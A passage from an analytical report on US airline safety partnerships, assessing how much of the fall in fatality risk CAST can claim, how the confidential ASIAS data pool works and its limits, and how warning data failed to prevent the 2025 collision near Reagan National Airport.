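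| Assumed trend without CAST | Risk in 2008 on that trend | Further cut needed to reach 17 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 83% |
| Falls by half, as worldwide | 50 | 66% |
| Falls as on rich countries' domestic flights between the 1980s and 1990s | 31 | 45% |

Any other cause that was new in those years may also account for part of the improvement in the last column, so CAST can't claim all of it. The estimates are rough because the trends come from different measures and periods, but even the most demanding one leaves a substantial improvement unexplained.

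A comparison with other rich countries would be a better test, since they flew similar aircraft and some had equally good records. According to Bozin, accidents in 1988–97 destroyed 0.5 aircraft per million departures in the United States and Canada, 0.5 in Oceania and 0.6 in the European countries that shared a joint aviation authority. If risk later fell much faster in the United States than in Europe or Australia, CAST would have a stronger claim.

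Barnett's figures for the next decade don't settle this. The risk on rich countries' domestic flights fell 81 percent, from 1 in 13 million in the 1990s to 1 in 70 million in 2000–06, but that group includes the United States. The risk fell by only a third on international flights between rich countries, and by 75 percent on flights within the developing world, where it started much higher.

Another problem with the comparison is that it would understate what CAST achieved if CAST helped other countries improve. Airbus and Europe's joint authority were members, and European regulators and manufacturers had a similar programme of their own. By 2007 China had committed to 27 of CAST's safety enhancements, according to AeroSafety World.

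### New equipment and new rules

Terrain accidents are the easiest part of the fall to explain. They made up 8.54 of the 43.9 aircraft-equivalents lost in 1987–2000, or 19 percent of the risk. By early 2009, no aircraft with a working terrain warning system had ever had such an accident (AeroSafety World, 2009). Eliminating these accidents would account for up to 19 points of the 83. But airlines and the FAA had begun to act before CAST's first team reported, so CAST can't take credit for all 19 points.

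Starting in March 1997, another rule required scheduled commuter aircraft with 10 or more seats to meet the stricter safety standards for large airlines, according to GAO. CAST's original accident data included these flights, so any improvement from the rule would appear in the same statistics as any improvement from CAST's work.

Loss of control is the largest part and the hardest to explain. It made up 26.41 of the 43.9 aircraft-equivalents, or 60 percent. If its share was the same at the start of the 83 percent fall, eliminating every other type of accident would have cut the total by only 40 percent. For the total to fall by 83 percent, the risk from loss of control would have had to fall by at least 72 percent.

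CAST had little time to bring that about. It accepted the analysis team's report on loss of control in December 2000, and the design fixes applied only to new types of aircraft. The other measures covered training, standard procedures and how airlines manage risk. These could have helped within a few years, but they seem unlikely to have had so large an effect that quickly.

Newer aircraft probably also helped. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* shows that the latest generation of jets has the lowest fatal accident rate, and credits each generation's technology for the improvement. Airbus has an interest in that explanation because it sells aircraft, and airlines that fly newer jets may also have better training and maintenance. Still, GAO attributed the earlier fall in accidents to similar advances: reliable jet engines, better instruments and navigation aids, and wider radar coverage.

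### CAST's estimate of its own share

CAST's measurement team estimated that the plan had cut fatality risk by 73 percent by the end of fiscal 2007. The figure comes from the same expert scoring of past accidents that the team used to rank fixes, so it is a model's prediction, not an observed fall in deaths. Matthews blurs this distinction in AeroSafety World by opening with the report that risk "declined 73 percent" and only later attributing the figure to the team's estimate.

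If the estimate is right, CAST deserves most of the credit. Its fixes would have reduced the risk from 100 to 27, and everything else would have had to cut the remaining risk by only 37 percent to reach 17. But the model counts terrain warnings as a CAST fix, although many airlines would have installed them anyway. It also depends on effectiveness ratings by specialists from the organisations that ran the programme. The 83 percent fall is compatible with those ratings, but also with much lower ones if other improvements did more.

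No independent body seems to have estimated CAST's share. GAO reviewed the programme in 2000, when most of the fixes had barely begun, and warned that fatal accidents were too rare to show whether any particular fix worked. Five Safer Skies teams had started carrying out fixes, but only the team on engine failures had a measurable test of success. In 2006, GAO told Congress that the FAA was still developing evaluations for some of its oversight programmes, so the extent of their effects remained unclear. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) cites industry statistics showing that US airline safety had improved more than 40-fold over several decades. An improvement that large must have had many causes, and most were at work before 1997.

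### The goal for 2025

CAST adopted its second goal in a new charter in 2011. Ken Hylander, a Delta executive who co-chaired the team, described it as another 50 percent cut in fatality risk from 2010 to 2025, according to AeroSafety World's *Safety News* (2011). The FAA similarly aimed to halve its own measure, deaths per 100 million people aboard, by 2025, with a final target of 4.4.

The FAA's target was easy to meet at first. The agency's *FY09 Portfolio of Goals* lists a limit of 8.7 for fiscal 2008 and a preliminary result of 0.42, which was already far below the level the agency hoped to reach 17 years later. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *FY 2026 Performance Plan* (2025) reports a rate of zero for fiscal 2024.

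Then, in January 2025, an airliner operated by PSA Airlines and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the airliner died, according to IATA (2026), the international airline association. To stay at 4.4 with 64 deaths, US airlines would have had to carry about 1.45 billion people that year, but they carry roughly a billion. The FAA therefore almost certainly missed its target. The count is higher than 64, because the definition in the FAA's *Portfolio of Goals FY 2008* (2008) covers everyone who dies as a result of an airline accident, which would include the three soldiers in the helicopter. It also covers scheduled commuter flights, such as the one that crashed in Alaska a week later and killed ten.

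CAST's measure treats the year differently, counting the collision as one full aircraft. It counts the crash of a UPS cargo jet in Louisville that November the same way, because it includes cargo flights and all three crew members died. The measure is based only on the share of people aboard who died, so it excludes those the crash killed on the ground.

CAST does not appear to have published a final result, and the answer depends heavily on the years it compares:

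- **2010 against 2025:** one aircraft-equivalent, a UPS freighter lost in Dubai, against two. The risk roughly doubled.
- **2006–10 against 2021–25:** about four, from passenger crashes at Lexington and Buffalo and freighter crashes in Japan and Dubai, against two. The fall is about half, right at the edge of the goal.
- **2006–10 against 2020–24:** about four against none. A year before the deadline, CAST could have reported a fall of nearly 100 percent.

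These rough counts ignore small changes in traffic, but they show that two crashes were enough to turn a complete success into a borderline result. That is a good reason to be wary of the 83 percent too. Worldwide fatality risk is also unstable. IATA reports that it nearly tripled, from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, because of a small number of fatal accidents.

### A better test

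The evidence supports a fall of roughly four-fifths in US fatality risk, sustained for about two decades. It is reasonable to think that CAST contributed, but the evidence does not support crediting it with a specific share of the fall. CAST's best claim is probably that it sped up and coordinated improvements that also had several other causes.

Comparing individual hazards would show more about CAST's effect than comparing total deaths. CAST's fixes reached airlines and countries at different times, so a researcher could check whether the events that precede a type of accident became less common soon after each airline adopted the relevant fix, and whether late adopters improved later. Hazards that CAST never worked on would show how much safety was improving without it. Matthews describes a simple version of this comparison for turbulence, where accidents appear to have fallen after CAST's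 projects began in 2003. But turbulence had killed only four people in 50 years, so preventing those accidents explains almost none of the 83 percent fall. For the deadlier hazards, the most useful evidence is in the airlines' flight recordings, which an outside researcher would need the airlines' permission to use.

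## ASIAS: pooling confidential airline data

As US accidents became rare, CAST had less to learn from. Ordinary flights offer far more evidence. US airlines made over eight million flights a year in 1987–2000, so a dangerous event that happens once in 10,000 flights would have happened more than 800 times a year, nearly always without harm. Analysts with data on these events can look for what they have in common before one ends in a crash.

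Many airlines already recorded such events, but each saw only its own records. In October 2007 the FAA and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) to combine them. Seven airlines signed the first agreements, according to ASIAS's *About* page.

### What goes into the pool

The most sensitive material comes from two voluntary programmes. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline routinely downloads recorded flight data from its aircraft and looks for events such as unstable approaches, when an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up shortly before landing. In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots and other employees report mistakes and hazards in their own words, with protection from legal and disciplinary action.

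| Source | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FOQA | What the aircraft did | Why the crew did it |
| ASAP reports | What employees noticed and why they acted as they did | Anything that nobody chose to report |
| Controllers' reports | The same events from the ground | What happened in the cockpit |
| Radar | The paths of aircraft, including those of airlines that contribute nothing | What the crew and controller said to each other |
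| Terrain and collision warnings | Where aircraft came close to the ground or each other | Whether the danger was real |

Analysts add weather reports and, for some studies, recordings of radio calls. Without the recordings, they may see an aircraft leave its planned route but not know that the controller had allowed a shortcut. Rosenkrans (2013), in *Sharing the Wealth*, reports that the analysts calculate trends but not rates from ASAP reports, because nobody knows how many events went unreported.

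FOQA has gaps too. One airline captured only 60 to 75 percent of its flight data each month because it lacked mechanics to download the rest, according to an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013).

### From one flight to a finding

Suppose a terrain warning sounds in an airliner that is following its published route. The aircraft records the warning, and the captain files an ASAP report. Under the arrangements that ASIAS used for most of its history, the two records then went through these steps:

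1. The airline removes the names of the crew and the company. It sends the records to MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs a research centre for the FAA.
2. MITRE sorts the captain's report into a standard category, because airlines label the same event differently. Software picks out the location from the text.
3. Analysts link the report and the flight data to the radar track and the weather.
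4. They count similar warnings at that place and compare the total with other places. The captain's flight is now one unit in a statistic.
5. A team from the member organisations takes the pattern to the ASIAS Executive Board, which can authorise an in-depth "directed study".
6. The board sends the findings to CAST, which decides whether the industry or the government should act. If CAST adopts a fix, ASIAS keeps counting to see whether the warnings become less common.

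Matching a pilot's report with a radar track requires knowing that both belong to the same flight, which could also reveal who was flying. ASIAS members agreed to link records this way only in 2015. According to the FAA (2020), MITRE encrypts and removes details such as the aircraft's tail number before merging the records. Analysts were still doing much of the merging by hand in 2020.

Airlines were even warier at first and refused to provide data unless it stayed on servers in their own data centres, which made analysis slow. They accepted central storage only after several years of working with MITRE.

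### Why airlines contribute

An airline that shares these records hands over evidence of its own mistakes. The FAA could use the records to fine the airline, lawyers to sue it, and rivals to take its customers. The founders had to agree on rules against such uses before anyone would share sensitive data.

Members may use the pooled data only to improve safety. Their agreements forbid using it for punishment, lawsuits or commercial purposes, and FAA staff cannot see which operator a record came from. Corey Stephens, an FAA analyst, told the Flight Safety Foundation in 2015 that members had left after mergers and bankruptcies, but never because someone had misused their data.

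MITRE, not the FAA, signs each member's agreement and holds the data. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but a journalist cannot use it to obtain flight data the FAA never possessed. Each contributor keeps ownership of the data it submits, according to the mission statement in ASIAS's *About*, and no other member can open that data directly.

Airlines also help decide what the analysts study. The Executive Board included the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, and it approved every analysis. This reassured the airlines but also gave them a way to block awkward questions. The 2013 audit mentions no case of this, though the auditors were not looking for one.

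Finally, only members can compare their own record with the anonymous average of the other airlines, which they have been able to do since 2010. Paul Morell, a US Airways vice president who co-chaired the board, told Rosenkrans that he might find a problem at one airport and wonder whether other airlines had it too. The comparison gives an airline a reason to contribute even if it would rather let its competitors supply the data.

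The FAA gives up the threat of strict enforcement over anything in the pooled data, the same threat that makes firms comply in Ayres and Braithwaite's sulphur game. It has to rely on its own inspections to catch an airline that breaks the rules.

### The legal protection

The FAA does receive some material from these partnerships, such as meeting papers and reports on which fixes companies have adopted. Federal law (49 U.S.C. 40123) protects certain safety information that people give the agency voluntarily. The detailed rules are in Part 193 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR Part 193), which the FAA created with *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001).

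The protection is not automatic. The FAA must first issue an order for the type of information concerned, and FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) goes through the findings it has to make:

- people provide the information voluntarily;
- the information concerns safety or security;
- disclosure would discourage people from providing it;
- receiving it helps the FAA do its job;
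- withholding it is consistent with the FAA's safety duties.

Once an order is in force, the information is exempt from Freedom of Information requests. The FAA issued such an order for ASAP reports in 2003. Its *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Safety Enhancements* (2005) gave the same protection to information on how airlines carry out CAST's fixes.

Part 193 covers only information the FAA receives through the protected programme. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the protection does not apply if an inspector learns the same fact in another way, so an airline cannot hide a violation by reporting it. The FAA may pass protected information to another safety agency only after that agency gives adequate assurances about how it will handle the information.

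### A new approach path at Denver

At Denver's airport, aircraft approach two parallel runways, 16L and 16R, in the same direction. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that directs the crew to climb or descend if another aircraft seems likely to hit them. Two aircraft correctly lined up with neighbouring runways can still come close enough to trigger it. A crew that responds to such a false alarm has to break off its approach near other traffic, and repeated false alarms may lead crews to ignore a real one.

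ASIAS began studying the risk of midair collision in 2008. Its analysts use software that finds clusters of collision alerts in radar tracks, which they have also built into the program the FAA uses to design new routes. ASIAS gave its analysis of Denver to a joint FAA and industry team assessing the collision risk there. This led in 2022 to a new approach to runway 16R, angled 3 degrees away from the straight path.

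A little trigonometry shows what the angle does. If the new path meets the old one at the start of the runway, the sideways distance between them is

extra separation = distance from the runway × tan 3°

| Distance from the runway | Extra separation |
|---|---|
| 10 nautical miles | about 3,200 feet |
| 5 nautical miles | about 1,600 feet |
| 1 nautical mile | about 320 feet |

So the change helps most far from the airport and very little just before landing. It came at the end of what ASIAS calls a decade-long effort. The programme's history doesn't give the number of alerts before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how well the new path worked.

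An earlier directed study, which ASIAS finished in 2008, began with reports of false or overcautious terrain warnings in Northern California. Analysts used the study's findings to locate other places in the country where such warnings were common. CAST's later fixes for nuisance warnings came from this work. ASIAS lists three such fixes, one more than the FAA's 2018 account.

In 2014 CAST adopted fixes for aircraft straying from their satellite-guided departure routes, its first for a hazard that had not yet caused any accident or incident. ASIAS says it has completed well over 150 studies, which led to 24 CAST safety enhancements and three FAA safety alerts, although its timeline lists four alerts. One of the alerts warned crews at San Francisco that they could run off the end of the runway if they used take-off calculations for a different runway.

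### The price of confidentiality

The pool is designed to find hazards that many airlines share, and is much less useful for finding one bad airline. Imagine 20 airlines of equal size. Nineteen have an unstable approach on 3 percent of their landings, and the last has one on 9 percent. The average is 3.3 percent, which would not cause concern. The last airline can see that it is far above the average, but the FAA cannot, so the agency has to rely on the airline to act or on an inspector to notice the problem independently.

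This limit follows from the promise not to use the data for punishment. But the Inspector General found in two audits that the FAA also withheld from its inspectors information that would not have identified any airline.

Congress ordered the first audit after a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009. The auditors visited three airlines, MITRE and several FAA offices. They also sent a questionnaire to all 893 inspectors and analysts who oversaw airlines at 26 randomly selected field offices, and 475 replied.

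ASIAS grew quickly to 44 member airlines, which together operated 95 percent of US airline flights, but many of them contributed only part of the data wanted for the programme.

| ASIAS in early 2013 | |
|---|---|
| Member airlines | 44 |
| Members sending pilots' ASAP reports | 39 |
| Members sending mechanics' ASAP reports | 19 |
| Members sending cabin crews' ASAP reports | 4 |
| Members sending FOQA data | 24 |
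| Share of all airline flights covered by FOQA data | about 41% |

MITRE considered the flight data a large enough sample of the airlines as a whole, but worried more about the particular airlines and aircraft missing from it. ASIAS had no flight data for some types of small airliner, each of which made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. The FAA could not order airlines to fill these gaps because FOQA and ASAP are both voluntary.

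The FAA also wanted ASIAS to predict risks before any incident occurred. The auditors judged that this was still several years away, and the FAA's plan for it ran to 2018.

Their sharpest criticism was that most inspectors never saw anything from the confidential part of ASIAS, which only about 70 FAA accounts could open. Of the 292 respondents who knew about ASIAS, 216 (74 percent) thought that seeing national trends would improve their oversight. An inspector could learn, for example, that a certain type of aircraft was having trouble at other airlines and check for it at their own. The 74 percent is weaker evidence than it sounds because it leaves out respondents who had never heard of ASIAS. The 216 were 45 percent of everyone who replied, and almost half of those who received the questionnaire didn't reply.

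Even without the survey, there is a case for giving inspectors the trends, because the FAA had already promised to do it. In 2009 it told the Inspector General that inspectors would have them by December 2010, then moved the date to December 2015. The headquarters office that would have turned the trends into inspection guidance told the auditors it could not do its job without the data. ASIAS officials said confidentiality prevented them from giving that office direct access.

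The FAA replied that airlines' confidential data was "never intended for use in air carrier surveillance", but it accepted all four of the auditors' recommendations. It had sent inspectors a summary of CAST's main risks and fixes in June 2013, and it promised to identify useful anonymous trends by September 2014. It asked the auditors to close their recommendation that it name an office responsible for passing on the trends. They refused because the FAA had not shown that it had made the responsibility clear to its staff.

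Congress asked for a second audit in 2018. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) reported that by September 2020 ASIAS had data from 41 airlines, which the FAA estimated made 99 percent of flights. But inspectors still had no access to national trends. The FAA now did not expect full predictive tools until 2025, and it had no robust way to prioritize requests for analysis. It accepted all three new recommendations and gave dates for acting on them.

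There is little evidence that the airlines' bargain caused this delay. Inspectors were asking for national figures without names, and the FAA had agreed years earlier that they should have them. The Executive Board, which included airlines, set the rules that restricted access, but the auditors do not report that any airline objected to sharing the trends. The 2013 audit points to more ordinary causes, including late inspection software and confusion over which office was responsible. On this evidence, the episode does not meet Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, deliberate and effective action by the industry.

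### Accident investigators and researchers

Accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gained limited access to ASIAS in November 2012, under an agreement that covers only US airlines' accidents in the United States. Investigators first ask informally whether ASIAS has anything relevant. If they then make a formal request and ASIAS approves it, they join a working group at MITRE with members of the ASIAS analysis team. In return, the NTSB gives ASIAS related data from its flight recorder archive.

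Investigators can publish what they find there only if they and the analysis team agree that it should become public and the ASIAS Executive Board then approves. If the board refuses, the NTSB cannot use the material in its report, "but they still have an idea of where they should go", Morell told Rosenkrans.

Rosenkrans gives two examples. If an airliner ran off a runway because its crew was slow to deploy the spoilers, panels on the wings that help it stop, the NTSB could not use ASIAS data to compare the crew with the industry norm. If ice in the fuel system made an aircraft land short of the runway, the board would probably allow a comparison with other airlines' experience, because the comparison would concern the equipment and not a particular crew or airline.

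The distinction protects the pilots and airlines that supply the data. But one of the most important questions in an investigation is often whether a crew's mistake was unusual. If most crews are slow with the spoilers, retraining one crew will not prevent the next accident. The agreement also gives airlines and manufacturers a say over evidence in an investigation that may criticise them. The NTSB still has the accident recorders and whatever it gathers itself, so the industry cannot block the investigation.

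Outside researchers have even less data to work with. In their second report on emerging hazards, published in 2024, the National Academies found that the sensitivity of aviation data and the lack of public data sets had limited open research on new ways to analyse such data. Their committee knew of no recent research on the subject by federal agencies. It also found gaps in the data and methods for predicting hazards from radically new technology. The committee wrote that voluntary reports remain vital, but that people may be less able to notice problems as automation takes over more tasks.

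A lack of outside research makes the programme's claims harder to test. There may also be nobody else with the data to find a pattern that MITRE's analysts overlook.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

ASIAS has expanded beyond airlines, and its members now include 45 airlines, 161 private and on-demand operators, 17 helicopter operators, four manufacturers and 15 universities, according to ASIAS. By 2020 its airline data covered more than 31 million flights, up from about nine million in early 2013. Membership does not give university researchers free access to the airlines' records. In 2020 the FAA said it could develop controlled access for them if members approved.

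The analysts now use machine learning to search for unusual patterns, and they also follow up tips from the field. In 2021 they completed a study of irregularities in the radio signals that guide aircraft to a runway. They could do this only because they had linked different records of the same flights. ASIAS began building a new set of tools in 2025, the year by which the FAA had expected to have full predictive capability.

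Membership is free and the FAA pays for the programme, so it depends on the federal budget. The agency told Congress in 2020 that its plans for artificial intelligence were subject to future funding, and that the long budget process made it harder to keep up with new technology.

In 2024, ASIAS became part of the US Aviation Safety Team, which grew out of the ASIAS Executive Board and now connects CAST with the teams for private aircraft, helicopters and drones. The team has one chair from the industry and one from the FAA. An ASIAS working group now first assesses a possible hazard, then passes it to another joint team, which decides whether to enter it in a shared national registry and study it further. The FAA and all the safety teams can use the registry, so airlines may learn sooner about hazards that helicopter pilots report.

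In August 2025 the FAA proposed an order to protect the registry and the safety team's other work under Part 193. NATA (2025), a trade association for aviation businesses, supported the proposal. The FAA made the order final on 28 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The order covers safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records that participants outside the FAA provide voluntarily, and the protection can last indefinitely. It does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse.

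The FAA can still publish anonymous or combined figures, for instance to explain why it is changing a rule. Under the proposal, though, details of a hazard stay confidential until the joint safety team has confirmed the hazard and agreed to publicize it. The order also protects information about how companies carry out the recommended fixes, so a passenger cannot use a Freedom of Information request to find out which airlines have adopted them.

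## The 2025 collision near Reagan National: warning data that led to no action

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter flew south along the Potomac River, past Reagan National Airport, on a published FAA helicopter route. A PSA Airlines jet was arriving from the south, and the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33, a shorter runway whose approach path crosses the helicopter route. The two aircraft collided about half a mile from the airport. All 67 people aboard died, 64 of them on the jet.

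The controller had told the helicopter crew about the jet two minutes earlier. The instructor pilot replied that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, in which pilots agree to watch another aircraft and keep clear of it themselves. The NTSB's chairwoman, Homendy, says in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the jet was one of five airplanes approaching in the dark. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) concludes that the instructor probably identified the wrong one.

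A helicopter flying the route over the east bank at the maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to runway 33. The altimeter of the helicopter in the collision probably read about 100 feet too low, an error that was within the permitted tolerances but larger than that gap.

In January 2026, the NTSB adopted a probable cause that lists the FAA's failures first. The agency had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed its routes or the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The air traffic system also relied too much on visual separation to keep traffic moving. Other causes were that the helicopter crew did not keep clear of the airplane, the overloaded tower team lost situational awareness, and the Army did not make sure its pilots knew about altimeter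 errors. The board listed poor data sharing only as a contributing factor.

### Which systems held the warnings

After the crash, investigators searched the safety databases for encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport.

| Source | What it held | Who could see it before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports | 85 close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 | Each airline (its own reports), ASIAS |
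| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 close calls, January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| NASA's confidential reporting system | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| Airlines' FOQA data | 78 automatic instructions to climb or descend and 5,328 milder traffic alerts, 2021 to 2024 | Each airline (its own data), ASIAS |
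| ARIA, software that scores the risk of encounters on radar | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| PDARS, an FAA archive of flight tracks | 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet on two helicopter routes, 348 of them within 500 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA air traffic staff |
| Army near-miss reports | None near the airport | The Army |

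Some of these events probably appear in several rows. The radar encounters were not all near collisions, because many of the pilots may have been properly keeping clear by sight, which radar doesn't record. More alarming, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically in 85 of the 15,214 encounters, or about two a month.

The dates in the PDARS row don't match the NTSB's monthly averages. January 2018 to February 2025 is 86 months, but the averages (65.6 and 5.6) fit only 62 months of data. The difference is exactly two years, so the count may leave out part of the pandemic. If the count covers all 86 months, the true averages are about 47 and 4.

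### What ASIAS and CAST had looked at

ASIAS had identified some collision risk near two bridges, one upriver and one downriver of the airport, using the climb or descend instructions issued by airliners' collision avoidance systems. To limit nuisance alarms, the systems withhold these instructions from a descending aircraft below 900 feet, so this method could not detect the risk at the crash site. The systems' milder alerts continue at lower altitudes, but about half the airliners using the airport didn't save them in their FOQA data.

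ASIAS and the FAA's air traffic branch also monitored collision risk across the country, and Reagan National did not stand out. For example, aircraft there received 13.9 instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, which put the airport 114th out of 257. The national analyses combined all the traffic at each airport and did not examine helicopters separately, so they could miss one very dangerous crossing at an airport with a good average.

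It is less clear whether CAST ever discussed the hazard. The NTSB asked the Army, PSA, the FAA and the main unions for pilots and controllers how they used safety data, but it did not ask CAST. Neither union had learned from the data that the risk of a collision at the airport was elevated, and the FAA's air traffic branch had not identified an elevated risk either. All three take part in CAST, so they would probably have known if CAST had found the problem.

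### Data that never reached the people who needed it

The Army was not a member of ASIAS. Defense Department policy required it to monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety, but an Army official told investigators that the department had declined to pay for the monitoring. The Army therefore didn't know how often helicopters flew too high on its usual routes. The FAA's tracks covered 523 military and civilian helicopter flights over 13 months along the stretch of river where the crash happened. On 260 of those flights, or 49 percent, the helicopter exceeded the maximum altitude at some point.

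Army pilots could report near misses, but none had reported one near the airport, apparently because they didn't recognise the danger. Several believed that the published altitude kept them clear of landing jets. Another pilot, who had flown the route about 200 times, had met traffic for runway 33 on fewer than ten flights, and the risk of a conflict had "never even crossed his mind".

Helicopter operators also got little feedback. When a helicopter set off an alarm in an airliner, the helicopter's pilot might never find out, and the FAA had no established process for telling the operator. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had triggered such alarms, which is good evidence that sharing the data earlier could have made some flights safer.

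PSA belonged to ASIAS. It reviewed its pilots' reports and compared its record with other airlines', although the shared figures took three to six months to arrive. It had no access to the ARIA or PDARS encounter data, and it found no increased risk of hitting a helicopter. With that data, it might have warned its crews about the route or told them to decline runway 33, since pilots can refuse a change of runway.

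### Data the FAA had and didn't use

The FAA's air traffic branch had access to nearly all the data in the table. ARIA was already selecting risky encounters for the branch's staff to review, including 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. According to the NTSB, their judgements were subjective and dealt mainly with whether anyone had broken a rule.

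Controllers in the airport's tower made much better use of the same ARIA reports. They had formed a helicopter working group after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, in the same area as the later crash. They used the reports to identify three places where a collision was most likely, including the point where the helicopter route met the approach to runway 33. Some FAA employees had therefore interpreted the data correctly years before the accident.

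The FAA turned down or shelved their proposal and several others:

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Move the helicopter route east, over a highway (first made after the 2013 near miss) | One member recalled hearing that government continuity or security ruled it out. Investigators could obtain no record of the request or a reply. |
| Mark the three hotspots on the helicopter chart (2022) | The charting office refused because "hotspots" referred to traffic on the ground and the chart's specification did not include them. |
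| Cut arrivals on the main runway from 36 to 32 an hour in good weather (2023) | District managers called the request "too political" and told staff to drop it, according to the tower's operations manager. |
| Switch on software that spaces out arriving aircraft, installed at least ten years before the crash | The FAA put it on hold, citing its budget and other priorities. |

The refusal to mark the hotspots is especially hard to defend. The charting office accepted the group's changes to helicopter zone boundaries, which came out of a review of noise complaints. If the word "hotspot" was the obstacle, the office could have chosen another word or changed the specification.

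The FAA's rules required annual reviews of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce a record of any review for the Washington chart. In June 2022, inspectors stopped an evaluation of the tower after about a day because they had already found 33 breaches of procedure. One inspector later told the tower's manager that he was worried about conflicts on the helicopter routes. A former quality specialist at the tower told investigators that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising concerns.

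### Did the partnership miss the hazard, or did the FAA ignore it?

One explanation is that the safety partnership studied what its members controlled. Airlines supplied most of the confidential data, so ASIAS had extensive data on airliners and much less on the helicopters flying beneath them. The Army's absence and the blind spot below 900 feet both fit this explanation.

But the partnership included the military and helicopter organisations. The Defense Department is on CAST's member list, and 15 helicopter organisations took part in ASIAS in 2024. ASIAS also had radar data, and in the days and weeks after the crash it gave investigators the count of 15,214 encounters. The programme could have produced a similar figure earlier if someone had asked for it. At Denver, it had looked for clusters of collision alarms, but near Reagan National that method could only find clusters in places where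 the alarms still worked.

The FAA's failure as the operator of air traffic control better explains the lack of action. The agency drew the route, ran the tower, set the arrival rate and received the controllers' proposals. If the Army had shared all its flight data, the FAA would have learned that helicopters often flew too high, but it could already have learned that from its own radar archive. More sharing would mainly have helped the Army and the airlines, by giving them grounds to change their own procedures or press the FAA to move the route.

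The FAA had its own reason to tolerate the risk, so industry influence is not needed to explain this failure. Fully separating helicopters from jets would have meant more delays and more work for controllers. Since 2004, a separate office inside the agency has overseen its air traffic branch, so the FAA was in effect regulating itself, without the outside threat of strictness that keeps firms honest in the sulphur game. The NTSB could investigate and recommend changes but could not compel them.

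### How airline schedules added to the danger

Airlines contributed to the traffic problem. The airport allows up to 67 scheduled takeoffs and landings an hour. According to its controllers, airlines often packed their slots for two consecutive hours into the last half of the first hour and the first half of the second. LaGuardia in New York prevents this by allocating slots in half-hour blocks.

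The bunching made it harder to fit departures between arrivals. The tower wanted four miles between landing aircraft, but on the night of the crash nine of the last 16 arrivals had less. To make room, controllers routinely asked some crews to switch to runway 33, which sent them across the helicopter route. They asked the PSA crew to switch after the previous crew had declined. Airlines had also replaced small aircraft with larger ones that often couldn't use the shorter runways, so more flights needed the main one.

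The industry did contribute to the accident in this way, but that falls short of capture. The airlines were using their slots as the rules allowed. They also benefited when the FAA kept the arrival rate high, and the "too political" remark suggests that managers expected outside resistance to a cut, though it's unclear from whom. Members of Congress could have been as likely to object as airlines, since seven of the 67 hourly slots exist because of a statute. Without evidence that airlines acted to block the cut, the case fails the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Three weeks after the crash, the FAA lowered the rate to 30 an hour, below what its staff had asked for in 2023.

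### Recommendations and responses

The NTSB made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. In letters sent on 17 February 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the recipients to reply within 90 days. On safety data, it recommended that:

- the FAA define a "close proximity encounter" objectively and publish a database of where such encounters happen;
- the FAA promptly tell everyone involved in a near collision or a collision alarm, while the data still exist;
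- the Army monitor flight data from its helicopters and find out why pilots don't report near misses;
- the Transportation Department's Inspector General audit data sharing at every air traffic control facility and publish the results, which the FAA should then act on.

The public database would be the biggest change. The case for keeping ASIAS data confidential doesn't apply to radar tracks, which the FAA collects whether or not anyone volunteers them. With a public count of encounters, a journalist or a local pilot could have noticed the crossing at runway 33 and asked why the FAA allowed it. Readers would still need to interpret the count carefully, since busy airports will have more encounters and many will be harmless.

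The board also asked the FAA to limit the number of flights at Reagan National in each half-hour period, as at LaGuardia, and asked the Transportation Department to set up an independent review of the safety culture in the FAA's air traffic branch.

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the crash and removed the dangerous stretch of route from its charts in March 2025. The NTSB judged that this went further than its urgent recommendation. Controllers began limited use of the arrival-spacing software that October, and the FAA expected full use by March 2026. The FAA also redrew other helicopter routes and zones around Washington to keep helicopters away from airliners.

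The FAA's administrator told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that the agency would replace its separate safety management systems with a single one to act faster on lessons from near misses. Homendy later presented the accident findings to a congressional committee and supplied the board's full analysis before the report was published.

The FAA has been less open with its own analysis. After the crash it studied helicopter routes at airports around the country, but left out Reagan National. In January 2026 it told the NTSB that it had since analysed the Washington routes in depth, but had not given the board the analysis by the time the accident report came out. The investigators also wrote that the agency had repeatedly failed to provide information they requested, sometimes after agreeing to provide it.

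## Southwest Airlines in 2007 and the Boeing 737 MAX: cooperation that weakened oversight

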